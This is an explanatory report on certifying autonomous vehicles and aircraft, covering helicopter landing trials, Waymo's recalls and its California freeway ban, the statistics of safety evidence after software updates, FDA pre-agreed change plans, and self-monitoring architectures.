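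Costello and colleagues propose using the pilots' checklist as a clearance envelope. The software may choose any site as long as every item stays within its limit. If it reaches a limit, it must revert to known behaviour, such as flying the escape route. The envelope is a run-time monitor, and it would let an authority approve the helicopter based on the limits it will not exceed, without predicting which site it will pick.

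| Checklist item | How the software or test team handled it | Did the flights test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A clear circle of 10 metres' radius, at least another 10 metres from any obstacle | Yes |
| Slope | Less than 3 degrees, half the helicopter's own limit | Yes |
| Wind | Estimated from the control inputs and the drift over the ground | Not separately |
| Elevation | No limit | No |
| Escape route | A planned path to a holding point, for use if something enters the site | Yes |
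| Power | No limit in the software, but the team kept at least 5% in reserve | No |

Elevation and power matter most in hot or mountainous places, where thin air reduces the power available. An approval based on these flights would need more evidence before it covered those places.

Costello and colleagues sorted the flights into the two stages of military testing. Developmental tests check a system against its contract, and operational tests check whether it can do its job in realistic conditions. The test team scripted the six developmental flights, which took place at Quantico, Virginia. The team placed equipment cases in the landing areas and drove a golf cart into the chosen site during approaches to see whether the helicopter would break off, which it did. To pass, the system needed 25 landings without the safety pilot stopping one for breaking a requirement, and it made 33.

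These flights did reveal a weakness in the software, which stopped searching as soon as it found a site within its limits, even if a better one was nearby. On one flight it chose a spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot took over to land somewhere better.

Three months later the helicopter made 15 operational flights at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps base in the California desert. This time Marines chose the landing areas. The software landed the helicopter 46 times, including once in a dust cloud that the team had feared would blind the laser scanner.

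The desert plants caused more trouble than the dust. The software counted anything about 11 inches high as an obstacle, including shrubs and tumbleweeds that a pilot would have ignored because the rotor's downwash would blow them away. On the first flight, the software found an acceptable landing spot in only two of four areas. At another site, Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags, which is standard practice, but the software treated the sandbags as an obstacle and chose a different spot. When Marines needed water delivered to an area full of bushes, the software could not find a site, so the safety pilot landed by hand.

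Costello and colleagues showed the results to senior officers who certify Navy pilots. The officers all agreed that the system was not capable of making decisions reserved for qualified pilots. The paper concludes that the Navy would not have cleared it for this mission.

None of the software's decisions in the desert would have created an unsafe condition, so the envelope worked as a protection. But without the safety pilot, the Marines would not have received their water. Raising the obstacle limit would let the helicopter land among more shrubs, but also among more rocks, so the software would have to distinguish shrubs from rocks to be both safe and useful.

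These results are a poor guide to what machines can do now. The system was a technology demonstration with deliberately large safety margins, and Costello and colleagues suggest that better sensors and suitable training images could help it distinguish a thin bush from a small rock. The sample is also small. Even 79 landings without an unsafe choice could not rule out, at 95% confidence, an unsafe choice in almost 4% of landings. One safety pilot flew every test, and he sometimes intervened before anyone could see how the software's choice would have turned out. The results are still relevant because a perfect score in scripted tests did not predict the result in the field, even though the software's method of choosing sites had not changed.

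Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force flew AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16, including in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. In 2025 Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent in a Gripen E fighter, also with a safety pilot. These flights show that learned software can control a fast aircraft in demanding manoeuvres, but they were experiments in reserved airspace and did not lead to an approval for unsupervised service. DARPA's team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so no single version of the software produced the whole flight record.

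### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's driverless cars have had similar trouble in public service. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates their passenger services. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not approve driving software before release, but companies must report safety defects to it and recall the affected vehicles. A recall of a driverless fleet may require only a software update.

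In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. It then recalled all 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation. The restrictions were an interim remedy that narrowed the operating domain but did not make the cars able to handle floods, and NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

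Closed freeway lanes proved harder to deal with:

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in which cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has added safeguards |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, then decides on a recall |
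| 16–29 June | None listed | Waymo updates the software and begins to resume freeway service on 25 June |
| 1 October–9 November | 11 more incidents in closed lanes | The California DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo stops freeway rides everywhere |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring incidents and the recall of 3,871 vehicles. According to the report, the software had failed to recognise construction zones, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the autumn incidents and a new recall of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on a permanent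 remedy at the end of November.

Drivers expect roadworks, but nobody had foreseen, or at least prevented, a car driving between the cones into one hazard while trying to avoid another. An operating domain can list construction zones without indicating that this could happen.

The approvals also lagged behind what Waymo was learning. In August 2026, between the June update and the autumn incidents, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) says that, apart from the geographic areas, its descriptions of the domain had not changed since the DMV approved them in March 2025, so they could not reflect anything Waymo had learned from the floods and closed lanes in spring 2026.

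None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, but the DMV called freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it did so because cars kept entering active construction zones after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. This was a reasonable basis for acting, since a car driving at speed where people are working on foot could kill someone. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it does not show how safely the cars handle freeway closures. The ban was also limited and let Waymo continue driving on ordinary streets, where its record is strong.

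Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before freeways reopen to them. It has not announced how much proof would be enough. If it wanted 95% confidence that a car enters no more than one closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to handle about 3,000 different closures without a mistake. Seven cars made the same kind of error on one night in May, so seven cars passing the same set of cones correctly would provide little more evidence than one car doing so.

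Two other recalls suggest that a correction can be too narrow. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo corrected this with an update, but eleven months later it had to recall the fleet because cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The causes may differ, but in both cases the car stopped when it should have and moved off too soon. A developer that finds such a fault with buses should also test how its cars respond to police officers, crossing guards and any other signal to wait.

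### Why a small update can have distant effects

Developers usually freeze the software before certifying it, so they have to certify every retrained version again. Rivera and Dietrich contrast this slow cycle with cars, some of which were already receiving updates every couple of weeks in 2020.

Before releasing a new version, developers run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has become worse. For a conventional program, they can also trace which parts use the changed code. If they correct the formula for stopping distance, they can often show that the code for opening the doors will behave exactly as before.

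This is much harder with a neural network, because the same weights help to produce many different answers. Consider a toy detector that scores objects from 0 to 1 for how orange they are and how much they are shaped like a cone. It reports a traffic cone if:

0.6 × orange + 0.6 × shape ≥ 1

A half-hidden cone scores 1 for orange and 0.5 for shape. Its total is 0.9, so the detector misses it. Suppose retraining raises the weight on orange from 0.6 to 0.9. The cone's total becomes 1.2, and the detector now finds it. But the back of an orange lorry scores 1 for orange and 0.2 for shape, so its total rises from 0.72 to 1.02 and the detector reports it as a cone too. The developers only wanted to find more cones, but the car may now brake behind lorries. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can list all such side effects by reading the changes.

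An update can introduce new errors even when average performance improves. Suppose the runway finder from the earlier example misplaces the runway in 1,000 of 100,000 test images, and a retrained version does so in 900. The new version may have corrected 100 errors and added none, or corrected 700 and added 600. If most of the 600 come from one airport, pilots who fly there have a worse system than before. Developers therefore need to compare the two versions image by image.

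Regression tests, like any tests of limited length, can also miss rare failures. Developers can reduce the risk by changing less. For example, Waymo's interim remedy for floods used maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from the water, so the company did not have to retrain anything.

### What 100 million miles are worth after an update

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a fatal crash. By the usual calculation, its operators can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per 100 million miles. They install a new version, which drives another 10 million miles without a fatal crash. The limit they can now claim depends on how they treat the old miles:

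| Treatment of the old miles | Miles that count | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 10 million | 30 |
| Count each as a tenth of a mile | 20 million | 15 |
| Count each as half a mile | 60 million | 5 |
| Keep them all | 110 million | 2.7 |

Discarding the miles driven before an update is the most cautious choice, but it would make every correction look like a setback, and a company might leave a known fault alone to protect its record. Keeping all the miles assumes that the update made nothing worse, which is what the operators need to find out. Discounting the old miles is a compromise, but the result depends heavily on the size of the discount, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

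It makes more sense to estimate the chance that the update made the system worse. Suppose regression tests and comparisons make engineers 90% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. The old miles count in full if they are right and not at all otherwise, so their confidence that the rate is below 3 starts at 90% × 95%, or about 86%. Better tests of the update would raise this figure immediately, whereas more miles with the old version could never raise it above 90%.

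Driving with the new version also helps, but mainly to detect large increases in the fatal crash rate. If a bad update would raise the rate to 30 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 10 million miles without a fatal crash reduce the chance that the update was bad from 10% to about 0.6%. If a bad update would raise the rate to 6, twice the original limit, the same driving reduces that chance from 10% to only about 6%.

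Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. At Waymo's rate of about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about 7 in 10 million miles on average, and 12 or more would be reason to suspect a higher rate. A version with twice that rate would reach 12 in that distance about two-thirds of the time.

Frequent updates also limit how much evidence can be gathered on each version. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in 17 days. If the fleet received a new version every six weeks, no version would drive more than about 25 million miles. Releasing each version to a tenth of the cars first would limit the harm from a bad one, but evidence would accumulate ten times more slowly. If engineers needed a week to notice a fault, those cars would have driven 420,000 miles by then, compared with 4.2 million for the whole fleet.

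Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come from a series of software releases and two generations of its driving system. They are good evidence about the company's ability to keep producing safe versions, but weaker evidence about the latest version. If a developer had made 20 comparable releases without a serious mistake, the chance of a serious mistake in the next release could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

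### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their risks, and explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as each version passes the agreed tests.

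Suppose software that detects strokes on brain scans has approval for two makes of scanner. The plan might allow the company to retrain it for a third make if the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes on new scans from that make. It might also require a regression test showing that performance on the original two makes has fallen by no more than one percentage point. The company cannot change that limit after seeing the results.

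Small losses can add up over several updates. If the plan allows each version to be one point worse than the one before, five updates could reduce performance by five points. The company should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. It also needs fresh test scans for each update.

A similar plan could have helped with Waymo's June update. The company and the DMV could have agreed in advance how many closures, and what kinds, the new software had to handle before the cars returned to freeways. Such a plan is much less useful for a condition that nobody has thought of, because neither the change nor its test will be in it.

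### Examining the system again

Even if a system's software is frozen and does not lose its skills as pilots do, its sensors wear out and its surroundings change, as when a city introduces a new kind of temporary barrier. Periodic recertification would therefore have to test the system under recent conditions, because the original examination would not cover these newer ones.

Examinations on fixed dates suit gradual changes better than sudden ones. If an authority examines a fleet once a year, a new problem will exist for six months on average before the next examination. The 4,000 cars in the example would drive about 110 million miles in that time. The ban came seven months after Waymo's first reported incident in a closed lane. An authority can respond faster if certain events trigger a new examination, such as a new version, a new city or a second incident of the same kind. For Waymo's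 freeway service, the second group of incidents came on 18 May, almost six months before the ban.

Examinations triggered by events depend on companies reporting those events, but a yearly examination does not. An authority could reasonably use both, with the yearly examination checking for changes that nobody reported.

### Can a system check its own approval?

Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that a system continuously check whether it is still within the limits of its certification. If it detected that it was leaving those limits, or about to, it would act to keep the problem from getting worse. Despite the paper's title, they do not expect the system to certify itself again.

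To do this, the system needs a safety model, which records the limits and assumptions behind its approval, and a self-model, which describes its parts and how they should behave. For example, the self-model might specify that a sensor sends 20 readings a second. If the rate falls to 10, the system can stop relying on that sensor, use others or change its mission. Incorrect readings that arrive on time are harder to detect.

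In Fisher and colleagues' main example, an unmanned aircraft must report its status to the ground at least once a second. Its self-model counts an antenna as working only if it can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor alerts the decision-making software that the aircraft can no longer send its reports. This may be wrong, because an antenna that can send but not receive also fails the definition. The decision-making software therefore checks what still works. If the antenna can send, the aircraft still meets the requirement. Otherwise, it may find another way to communicate or make an emergency landing.

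*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* deals with sensors that degrade gradually until the information they provide is no longer good enough for sound decisions in flight. The dissertation uses simulation to demonstrate an objective measure of when that information is still adequate. This measure could serve as one of the limits in a safety model.

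Fisher and colleagues present an architecture without test results, and they expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand. They criticise current certification for assuming that engineers can identify a fixed set of hazards beforehand, but their safety model comes from the same certification process. Their monitors, like any run-time monitors, can enforce only the limits that someone has specified.

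Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs address part of this gap, but recognising a hazard is not always enough. Waymo's car had already detected the water on the flooded road, yet its software did not treat it as a reason to stop. A stricter rule, to stop for anything the system cannot confirm is safe, would have kept the car out of the flood, but the helicopter at Twentynine Palms followed a similar rule and could not deliver its cargo of water.
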